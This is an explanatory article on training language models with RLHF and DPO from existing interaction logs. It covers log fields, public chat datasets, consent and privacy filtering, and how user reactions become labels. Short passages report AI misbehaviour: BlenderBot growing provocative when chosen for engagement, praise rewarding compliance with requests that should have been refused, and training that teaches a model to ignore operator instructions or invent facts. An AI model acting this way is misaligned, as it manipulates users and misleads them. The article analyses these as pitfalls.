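# Bootstrapping reinforcement learning from human feedback with existing interaction data

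## What it means to start from interaction logs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, and training makes the kind they liked more probable. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what a good result is but most people can recognise one, such as explaining something clearly or writing a good joke. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's early popularity to simulated robots and Atari games. Language models have since become its main use.

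In the textbook version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company hires raters and has the model produce outputs for them to judge. A system that already has users can also draw on its interaction log, which records contexts, the system's outputs and what the user did next. Bootstrapping from the log means training a first improved model on it before paying for any new judgements, then training on that model's own outputs and new feedback on them.

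Interaction logs are large and contain questions that people really had, but they are underused. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) says that more computing goes into answering users than into training, yet effective methods for learning directly from those exchanges are still lacking, and it proposes one. Part of the reason is that nobody collected the logs for training. They hold one answer per question, from an old model, followed by a reaction that may not be about the answer.

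### Policies, rewards and whose outputs they are

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the output is the next reply. Chaudhari and colleagues instead treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate output. The model picks a token from its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models), adds it to the text and picks again. Here the output is the whole reply, because people mostly judge whole replies. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

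A reward is a number that rates how good an output is in its situation. Conversations have no built-in reward like the score in an Atari game, so RLHF has to construct one. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, this requires assuming that a function from outputs to numbers can represent what people want, and that a neural network can approximate this function. With limited feedback, the approximation will be wrong in places, especially on outputs unlike those that people judged. The people who evaluate the finished model may also differ from those whose feedback trained it, as they do when users supply the training signal and hired raters run the test.

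On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are outputs sampled from any other model. A log is off-policy almost by definition, because its logging policy (the model and sampling settings that produced the outputs) is an older model, or usually several older models over the life of a service. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who tune models on preferences also use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that they started from. By that standard, last week's log might count as on-policy. The strict sense is safer for work with logs, because the policy begins to move away from that checkpoint with the first update.

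### Imitation, a reward model, and optimisation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the three-stage recipe that Lambert still treats as canonical. OpenAI used it to produce its InstructGPT models.

Post-training begins with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict examples of good answers token by token. This mostly gets the model to answer at all. Lambert gives the raw Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, and the model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences. Imitation is limited because it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

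The next stage fits a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score outputs in place of a person. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, which gives a preference pair. To get from choices to scores, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of choosing answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depend on their rewards, $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$:

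$$P(\text{raters choose } y_1) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, raters should pick the better one about 73% of the time; if the rewards are equal, they should pick each answer half the time. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, so training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Pairs therefore carry no information about whether either answer was good, whereas a thumbs-down carries some, which is one reason the two kinds of feedback are hard to combine.

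In the optimisation stage the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. Without a brake it would also shift towards whatever the reward model scores too highly by mistake. The brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of imitation:

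$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log of the ratio of new probability to reference probability, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

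This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale with $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one.

Suppose the reference model gives two replies 50% of the time each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5, so the better reply ends at 88% and the worse at 12%. With β = 2, the split is only 62% to 38%. Even with β = 0.5, always giving the better reply has a lower net reward than the 88/12 split. It gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of about 0.35, for a net of 0.65, while the 88/12 split gets an average reward of 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16, for a net of 0.72.

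The multiplication matters for logs because it limits how far training can raise the probability of a reply that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose there is a third reply, much better than the others, with a reward of 3 and a reference probability of one in a thousand. Its probability rises to about 9% at β = 0.5, but only to about 0.3% at β = 2. A reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training does worse than the formula because it works from samples, and a batch of a hundred replies has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing the one-in-a-thousand reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says more generally that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that the model already makes and can't reinforce one that the model never makes.

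Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible reply. The usual way round is a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with sampling inside the training loop. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter path, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss on the policy itself, averaged over preference pairs:

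$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the current policy ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

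DPO is a natural candidate for old data because it needs no new samples, but in its basic form it assumes that both answers in each pair come from the reference model. When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers to stand in for it. A team with a log from a retired model is in much the same position.

This is now only part of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passing code test, as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, while human preferences are used to make assistants helpful, harmless and honest. The choice depends on the task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using checked rewards because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, which avoided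 the need for a noisy reward model, but few conversations with customers can be checked this way.

### Prompts, answers and reactions

An interaction log contains the prompts people sent, the system's answers, and the users' reactions. These can be used separately, and each has its own problems.

Prompts are the easiest part of a log to reuse alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, did this with HH-RLHF, an older public dataset of human preference pairs. Its reinforcement learning stage kept the prompts and ignored the old answers and preference labels. The current model wrote new answers, and an openly available reward model scored them. This removes the off-policy problem, since every answer is now the model's own, but the judgement has to come from somewhere other than the log. The prompts are also biased, because people adapt what they ask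 to what the system can do. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, users rarely sent plain instructions to the regular GPT-3 models, presumably because those models didn't follow them well. A log of GPT-3 traffic would have been a poor guide to what people wanted from an assistant. Users also put their names, account numbers and troubles in prompts.

Logged answers need their prompts for context but can be used without the users' reactions. A team can select good answers for the new model to imitate, or ask new raters to judge the old answers. The danger is that the new model will learn the old system's mistakes. If the old system confidently gave the wrong refund period for two years, a model trained to imitate it will do the same. New ratings would catch some of these errors, but they would cover only the old model's answers, and the new model will make mistakes of its own.

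Interaction logs look like ready-made human feedback because they contain users' reactions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* divides conversations into triples of history, response and the user's next message, and trains on these without preference labels or a reward model. A reaction can also be useful when the response itself is discarded. If a customer writes "no, I meant the March invoice", adding that detail to the original question makes a better prompt. Another use is to count complaints and find where they cluster.

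Users' reactions can be hard to interpret. Explicit feedback, a judgement given on purpose such as a thumbs-down, is fairly clear but scarce. Implicit feedback is behaviour read as a judgement, such as rephrasing a question or leaving. That reading can be wrong, since a user may thank the assistant for a wrong answer before trying it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two collections of real chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS, to test whether the content of users' feedback helps training beyond its being positive or negative. The content helped on a test of short, human-designed questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and trains on a user's longer history together with the immediate reaction. Interaction logs probably contain a usable signal, but a team should check its own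 log before assuming it has one.

Interaction logs also have the wrong format for the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO, which both need two answers to the same prompt. A log normally has only one answer per prompt, so even a million logged replies can contain no preference pairs.

### How InstructGPT began

InstructGPT is the best-known case of a team that had no suitable log and built one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Since users weren't sending many instructions, the labellers wrote the first prompts themselves: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had named when applying for access. They also wrote model answers. OpenAI trained early models on these demonstrations and put the models on the Playground, its web page for trying out models. It then used the prompts users sent there in the later stages.

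The shift from labellers to users shows up in the sizes of the training sets:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by users | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Optimisation | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The labellers' share of the imitation set is somewhat inflated, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The reward model's 33,000 prompts yield at least about 200,000 pairs, since ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. These pairs are not independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training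 batch.

OpenAI repeatedly notified Playground customers that it might train on their data, and the team used no data from customers who ran the models in production. It filtered personal information out of the training prompts, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and never split a user's prompts between the training and test data.

Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full-size GPT-3. These results are from 2022 and the models have long since been replaced, but OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

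Ouyang and colleagues also compared realistic prompts with public datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, with about a million examples each. On prompts from real customers, both models did slightly worse than the model that had only imitated about 13,000 demonstrations. Part of their explanation is that classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Most of the demonstration prompts came from labellers, so this is evidence for using prompts that resemble real use, and only indirect evidence for using logs.

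InstructGPT reused only the prompts from the interaction log, so it does not prove that a model can learn from its users' reactions. Contractors made all the judgements, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. The next message would sometimes show what the user wanted, which is a fair part of the case for looking at reactions.

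### A help desk, and the order of the work

In a hypothetical example, a company that sells home internet routers runs a help-desk assistant, a language model that answers customers in a chat window. Its log holds 200,000 conversations with three assistant replies each, or 600,000 replies in total. In every conversation, the customer writes back after the first two replies but not after the third, so 400,000 replies are followed by a user message and 200,000 are not. Silence after the last reply could mean that the router works again or that the customer gave up and phoned. Customers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to 6,000 replies, or 1% of the total.

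So the company has 600,000 contexts a new model could reply to, 600,000 old answers of unknown quality, 400,000 messages that might contain a judgement, and 6,000 explicit judgements from the kind of customer who uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but no preference pairs.

The team first checks whether the log records which model wrote each reply and with what settings, and whether the company may train on it. Next, the team extracts signals by deciding how to count a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a rephrased question or a silence, and tests those decisions against people's judgement on a sample. Training a first model makes sense only after these steps. The company then has to test the model, but old logs allow only part of this testing because they contain no reactions to replies that the old assistant never gave. If the model passes, a limited release collects fresh feedback on its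 own replies, which is relevant to the mistakes it makes now. The team then repeats the cycle, as often as weekly. From the second round on, the log mixes replies from at least two models, so it needs to record which model wrote each reply from the start.

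## What the log must contain and what may be used

Services usually keep logs for debugging and billing, so a team that later wants to train on them has to work with whatever the engineers saved. The table lists what to store for each reply and what goes wrong if it is missing.

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The conversation so far, hidden instructions, retrieved documents and tool results | Raters can't tell a poor reply from one that followed an instruction, and the new model trains on a different question from the one the old model received |
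| Exact output shown | The displayed text, plus the model's raw text if the service changed it | Reactions end up attached to words that the user never saw |
| Model version and sampling settings | Checkpoint, temperature and any rule that drops unlikely tokens | A change of model looks like a change in users |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each sampled token under those settings | The propensity is gone, which rules out many tests of a new model on old data |
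| Alternatives | Other candidate replies, whether the user saw them, and how the service chose | The team loses material for preference pairs and misjudges how likely the displayed reply was |
| Next action | The next message, rating, edit, copy or departure, and the delay before it | There is no implicit feedback to learn from |
| Eventual outcome | Whether the problem went away, for instance no second ticket within a week | Training favours replies that please immediately over replies that work |
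| Time | When each message arrived | Outdated answers look correct, and the team can't keep the latest weeks aside for testing |
| Pseudonymous user identifier | A random code that stays the same across visits | A few heavy users can dominate, one person can land in both training and test data, and nobody can find a user's records to delete them |

Each record must also include a conversation identifier, which terms the user had accepted at the time, and whether they had opted out of training.

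Hidden instructions are easy to lose because engineers tend to keep them in a configuration file, separate from the conversation. Suppose the router company told its assistant in March to send all refund questions to a human. A rater who sees only the chat will mark "I can't help with refunds" as a bad answer, and training on that rating teaches the next model to ignore such instructions. Each record only needs the version number of the instructions, as long as somebody keeps the old versions.

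Token probabilities are easy to save but hard to reconstruct later. Recomputing them requires the old weights, the exact context and the sampling settings, and a company that rents its model may lose access to it when the supplier retires it. The sampling settings matter because they change the probabilities. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks the less likely one about 16% of the time, and sampling at a temperature of zero never picks it.

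### Two public logs

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public chat logs that Liu and colleagues used, are useful despite falling well short of this list. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes giving people free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page in exchange for their transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws on a free site where visitors could chat with one model or with two side by side.

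| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | Versions of GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models; Vicuna-13B, an open model, has 49% of conversations |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% |
| Consent | An agreement screen, then a separate question about publication | Terms of use |
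| Stored with the text | Time, model, country and state, scrambled IP address, browser headers | Conversation identifier, model, language, moderation flags |

Neither paper lists sampling settings, token probabilities or eventual outcomes among the released fields. LMSYS-Chat-1M also lacks timestamps and user identifiers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people's prompting habits form, uses WildChat instead, citing LMSYS-Chat-1M's limited metadata. The site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M collected votes on answers, but Zheng and colleagues held them back to check their quality first. In the site's side-by-side mode, users saw two answers, but the released record names only one model and doesn't identify the interface, so a follow-up such as "the other one is better" refers to an answer that isn't in the record.

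WildChat's scrambled IP addresses roughly identify users, but its chatbot service stored each exchange separately. Zhao and colleagues had to join 2.7 million exchanges into about 1.05 million conversations by matching their histories, IP addresses and browser headers. Some users' IP addresses changed partway through a conversation. A conversation identifier would have made this matching unnecessary.

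Neither site required registration, and their users weren't typical of the general public. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Zhao and colleagues expect that most of its users had some connection to IT. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of WildChat's user turns as toxic. Zheng and colleagues describe the LMSYS users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to send adversarial or explicit prompts early.

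Ordinary users are most clearly missing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot requests. In WildChat they fell from 32% to 17%, while text generation rose to 55%, compared with 12% in Copilot. WildChat users most resembled Copilot's most active users, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine, which probably explains some of the difference in lookups. But a company whose customers mostly ask short factual questions would be unwise to assume that WildChat resembles its traffic.

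### Judging whether a log is adequate

The range of tasks and users in the log matters most, and a team can compare it with the traffic it expects. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the opening prompts of one dataset and measured the probability it assigned to the prompts in another. The router company could fine-tune a model on its own log in the same way and test it on a few hundred questions from the customers it hopes to serve next. Questions that get a very low probability point to gaps in the log.

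Collecting logs for longer may not fill those gaps. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that individuals' habits barely changed. The overall mix of requests changed about three times as much as individuals did, because new users differed from earlier ones. Light and heavy users differed from each other about ten times as much as individuals changed. Another six months of logs from the same customers would probably add many conversations but little variety.

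The share of replies with any reaction depends heavily on what counts as a reaction. In about 59% of WildChat conversations, the user never writes back after the first reply. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 longer WildChat conversations and found some in about 12.8% of them. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, counting rephrasings and requests for missing detail as feedback, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough that a feedback rate means little without a definition of feedback. A team should also count reactions separately for each kind of request. Of the router company's 6,000 ratings, 5,000 concern forgotten passwords, which leaves only 1,000 for all other requests.

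The effects of a conversation's date and its model version are hard to separate when one model replaces another. In April and May 2023, WildChat's classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's turns than of the users' turns. The chatbot's share dropped sharply after June, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. Without dates and model names, an analyst might have attributed the drop to better-behaved users. WildChat has no GPT-4 traffic from July to October 2023 because the budget ran out, so a plain comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations partly compares different months. Logs from several versions are most useful when the versions ran at the same time and the service assigned users to them at random.

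Duplicates and automated traffic can make a log look much larger than it is. Zheng and colleagues clustered a sample of LMSYS prompts by topic and found two clusters full of near-identical messages, which they suspect came from scripts. In WildChat, seven jailbreak prompts, written to get a model past its restrictions, appear a total of 9,845 times, often as exact copies of versions circulating online. Hicke and Tomlinson removed IP addresses that looked like shared networks, including any with more than 161 conversations, which eliminated under 0.2% of the addresses but about 21% of the conversations. They also dropped everything from September 2024 onwards because the later data had large spikes of templated requests for tasks such as translation. Some of the removed traffic may have come from real people, and a translation company might want to keep the templated requests. But a team should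 know how much of its log comes from its busiest sources before it quotes a total.

### Why a million logs may be too few

A million logs of one kind of request can be worth less than a few thousand varied ones because similar records repeat the same information. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a log holds $n$ replies, with $m$ replies for each kind of request, and the quality of two replies to the same kind has correlation $\rho$, the log is worth about as much as

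$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies for estimating average quality across all the kinds of request that users might send. Take a correlation of 0.05. A million replies spread over 20 kinds of request are worth about 400 independent replies, while 2,000 replies spread over 1,000 kinds are worth about 1,900. The formula is about estimating an average and doesn't carry over exactly to training, but the ten-thousandth answer about a forgotten password adds very little there too. And if nearly all future customers will ask about forgotten passwords, the narrow log is fine.

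Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that more text alone improves a model little. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 45,000 LMSYS conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, about 33 million tokens. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point chat test graded by GPT-4, rose from 3.95 to 6.03. A Vicuna model of the same size, trained on 370 million tokens, more than ten times as much text, scored 6.17. The comparison is from 2023 and varied the amount of text rather than the range of requests, and some test questions may have been in the training data.

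Broad logs can also contain clusters of very similar requests. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both datasets, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A team that samples WildChat at random will get many of these, so it makes sense to cap the number of conversations from each cluster as well as from each user.

### What users have agreed to

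A developer that has a log may still lack permission to train on it. WildChat's users had to accept an agreement on data collection and sharing, then separately confirm that their data could be published. Commercial chatbots mostly rely on a setting. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI turns its training setting on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans and leaves it off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Users can turn it off under Data Controls, but earlier conversations remain eligible for review.

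Press accounts of Anthropic's setting conflict. International Business Times Australia calls it opt-in, while Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says such settings start switched on in every consumer chatbot its writer could think of. Both could be right if "opted in" only means the switch is on. Google is more direct about human readers, warning on its Gemini privacy page that "humans may review some saved chats", as Tom's Hardware notes. None of these settings gives permission to another company that builds a product on the provider's model, so that company needs its own agreement with its users.

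A setting that is on by default is also weak evidence that users expect people to read their chats. Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (404 Media, 14 September 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate replies. According to International Business Times Australia, each reviewer summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven. Logs usually lack preference pairs, but this process can supply them because each real prompt gets several rated answers. Under the guidelines, reviewers mark down flattery, emojis and claims to human experience. They don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware, so a high score doesn't indicate that an answer is right. One reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other.

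The reviewers don't see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include personal context and sometimes location. In some conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal details first and acknowledged that some get through. It didn't directly answer whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, it pointed to a page with a notice that people may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, which helps OpenAI's case, though one of the reviewers Cox interviewed didn't think users knew. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. A year earlier, Smith (2025) had reported similar work at Meta in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users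 sharing private information*.

### What a privacy filter removes

OpenAI runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter before reviewers see them. It released a public version in April 2026. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter looks for eight categories of information: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter can miss unusual names, initials and unfamiliar kinds of identifier, and it may do worse outside English. OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity. Illness, debt and divorce aren't among the categories, so a message saying that the only dentist in a small village has just left his wife could pass through unchanged.

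On a synthetic benchmark, the released filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it flagged was correct. The second figure rose to about 97% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark. If the router company's 200,000 conversations contain 150,000 personal details, a filter that misses 2% leaves 3,000 in the log. The real number could be much higher. On one specialised task, the filter's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 54% until OpenAI fine-tuned it on a small amount of data from that task, which raised the score to 96%. OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally, so the benchmark figures don't measure how much personal information reaches Project Lily's reviewers.

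A company should test the filter on a few hundred of its own conversations, checking for both private details it misses and harmless text it masks. If the filter masks a router's error code as an account number, the answer may no longer make sense. Masking also changes the text that the old model responded to, so the team should save token probabilities from the original exchange rather than recompute them from the masked copy.

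### Deletion and other companies' outputs

When a customer asks for deletion, the company can erase the conversation from the log and from future training sets, but any model already trained on it will still be influenced by it and may have memorised parts of it. Undoing that reliably means retraining from a checkpoint made before the conversation was used. With weekly updates, one old conversation may have influenced dozens of later checkpoints, so the team needs a record of which conversations went into each one. Anonymising the data can make deletion harder, because nobody can find a user's records once the link to that user is gone. Tom's Hardware notes that a deleted ChatGPT conversation may already be in an anonymised dataset.

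If an assistant runs on a rented model, the supplier's terms may also limit how its logs can be used. These terms commonly forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so a company that trains its own replacement for a rented assistant may breach them even if every user has agreed to the use of their data. A public dataset's licence doesn't necessarily permit this use either. Every answer in WildChat came from an OpenAI model, so anyone who wants to imitate those answers in a commercial product should read OpenAI's terms as well as the dataset's licence.

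Developers can avoid the contractual problem by using only answers from open models whose licences allow it. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 39,000 such conversations that users had upvoted, and it scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a little below the 6.03 of a model trained on proprietary models' answers. To improve quality, they also suggest keeping the prompts and having a stronger model write new answers. This also avoids the contractual problem if the stronger model's terms allow training on its outputs.

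| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use the log fully | Users know about training and human review, and the team respects their opt-outs. The supplier's terms allow training on the answers. Records hold the full context, exact output and model version, and enough varied replies have reactions. |
| Use the prompts only | Users' permission covers their prompts, but the supplier's terms restrict the answers, the answers are out of date, nobody knows which model wrote them, or reactions are missing or unreliable. |
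| Don't use it | There is no permission to train, the team can't carry out deletion requests, the filter fails on a sample of real conversations, or little remains after removing duplicates and automated traffic. |

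## Turning user reactions into training signals

Suppose the router company is allowed to use its full log, which has 6,000 thumb ratings and 400,000 customer messages that follow a reply. It has to decide what each rating or message shows about the reply, which isn't always obvious. A customer who asks "how do I reset it?" twice may have received a useless answer the first time, or may be resetting a second router.

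### What each reaction measures

| Reaction | What it measures | Who probably gives it | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb rating | The user's opinion of one reply on reading it | People with strong feelings, and people who rate things out of habit | Anger at a company policy, a slip of the finger, pleasure at flattery |
| Complaint or correction | A fault that the user noticed and bothered to mention | People who know enough to spot the fault and still need an answer | The user's own mistake, or a vague original request |
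| Rephrased request | The user wants another attempt | People who treat a chat window like a search box | A change of mind, a wish for variety, a test of the model |
| Edit kept or reverted | How much of the model's text was fit to use | People working on documents or code, with the skill to correct them | New facts, house style, hasty acceptance, a change of plan |
| Silence | Only that the conversation stopped | Nearly everyone, sooner or later | A solved problem, giving up, an interruption |

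The column on who reacts contains guesses, which a team should test on its own users because people may react to good and bad replies at different rates. If a fifth of replies are bad, and users rate 4% of the bad ones but only 1% of the good ones, half of all ratings will be of bad replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) write in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* that ordinary users may not want the burden of rating replies, and that the ratings they do give may be unreliable.

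Users write complaints far more often than praise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. In the remaining 223, they found 101 pieces of feedback. Users rephrased a request 37 times, asked for missing detail 24 times, corrected the model 18 times and told it that it was wrong without correcting it 13 times. They praised it 9 times. Users probably praise less because praise won't get them a better answer, as a correction may, so rare praise is weak evidence that they are unhappy.

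Users can also praise a model for the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both LMSYS and WildChat. In examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Treating all praise as a positive training signal would reinforce some of those answers.

Requests for revision are ambiguous too. Someone who asks for a cover letter and then writes "make it shorter" may dislike the letter or may just be refining a draft. Such requests made up half of the dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues' expert annotators found in a sample of WildChat, while factual errors made up 19%. For a writing assistant, labeling these requests as dissatisfaction may count ordinary collaboration as failure. On a help desk, a customer who asks for the instructions again is more likely to be having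 trouble.

Edits are the most detailed signal because the user's final text shows what the model should have written. If the router company's staff use the assistant to draft emails, a draft sent unchanged was probably acceptable, and any edits show how to correct it. But an employee may have added a delivery date that the model couldn't have known, and training on that edit teaches the model to invent dates. People also accept text in a hurry and undo it five minutes later, so it makes sense to record whether accepted text stays in place. Code completion tools can collect this kind of signal in bulk.

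A user's silence is the hardest signal to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older set of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 reactions. Counting every reply that drew no complaint as good would have mislabelled about three quarters of those errors.

Pang and colleagues tried several crude signals on BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, using 3.1 million messages each from the bot and its users. Depending on the signal, they counted a bot message as good if the user answered, if the answer was long, or if another model detected joy or positive feeling in the answer. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and picked the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers then compared this reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. The lead in the table is the percentage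 of comparisons the picked reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal used to pick the reply | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | n/a | 17% | 9% |
| The user answers | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The answer has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The answer is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

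Choosing replies that were likely to get any response from the user made BlenderBot more provocative, and people didn't like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking users is one way to keep them talking. The results are from 2023 and a small model, but the problem doesn't depend on the model. On a help desk, a response might even be a sign of failure, since users may stop writing once their router works.

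### From a message to a label

The first step is to find the reply that a user's message refers to, which is usually the latest one. Liu and colleagues assume that it always is, though they acknowledge that a user may want to revise an earlier answer. If a customer has seen three drafts and writes "the first one was better", the praise applies to the first draft. The classifier therefore needs the whole conversation and should identify which reply the user is reacting to, as well as the reaction.

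Some messages don't refer to any reply because the user has changed the subject. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which of a user's stored preferences to bring into a conversation. The system compares each message with the user's previous one and lowers the feedback score when the two have little in common.

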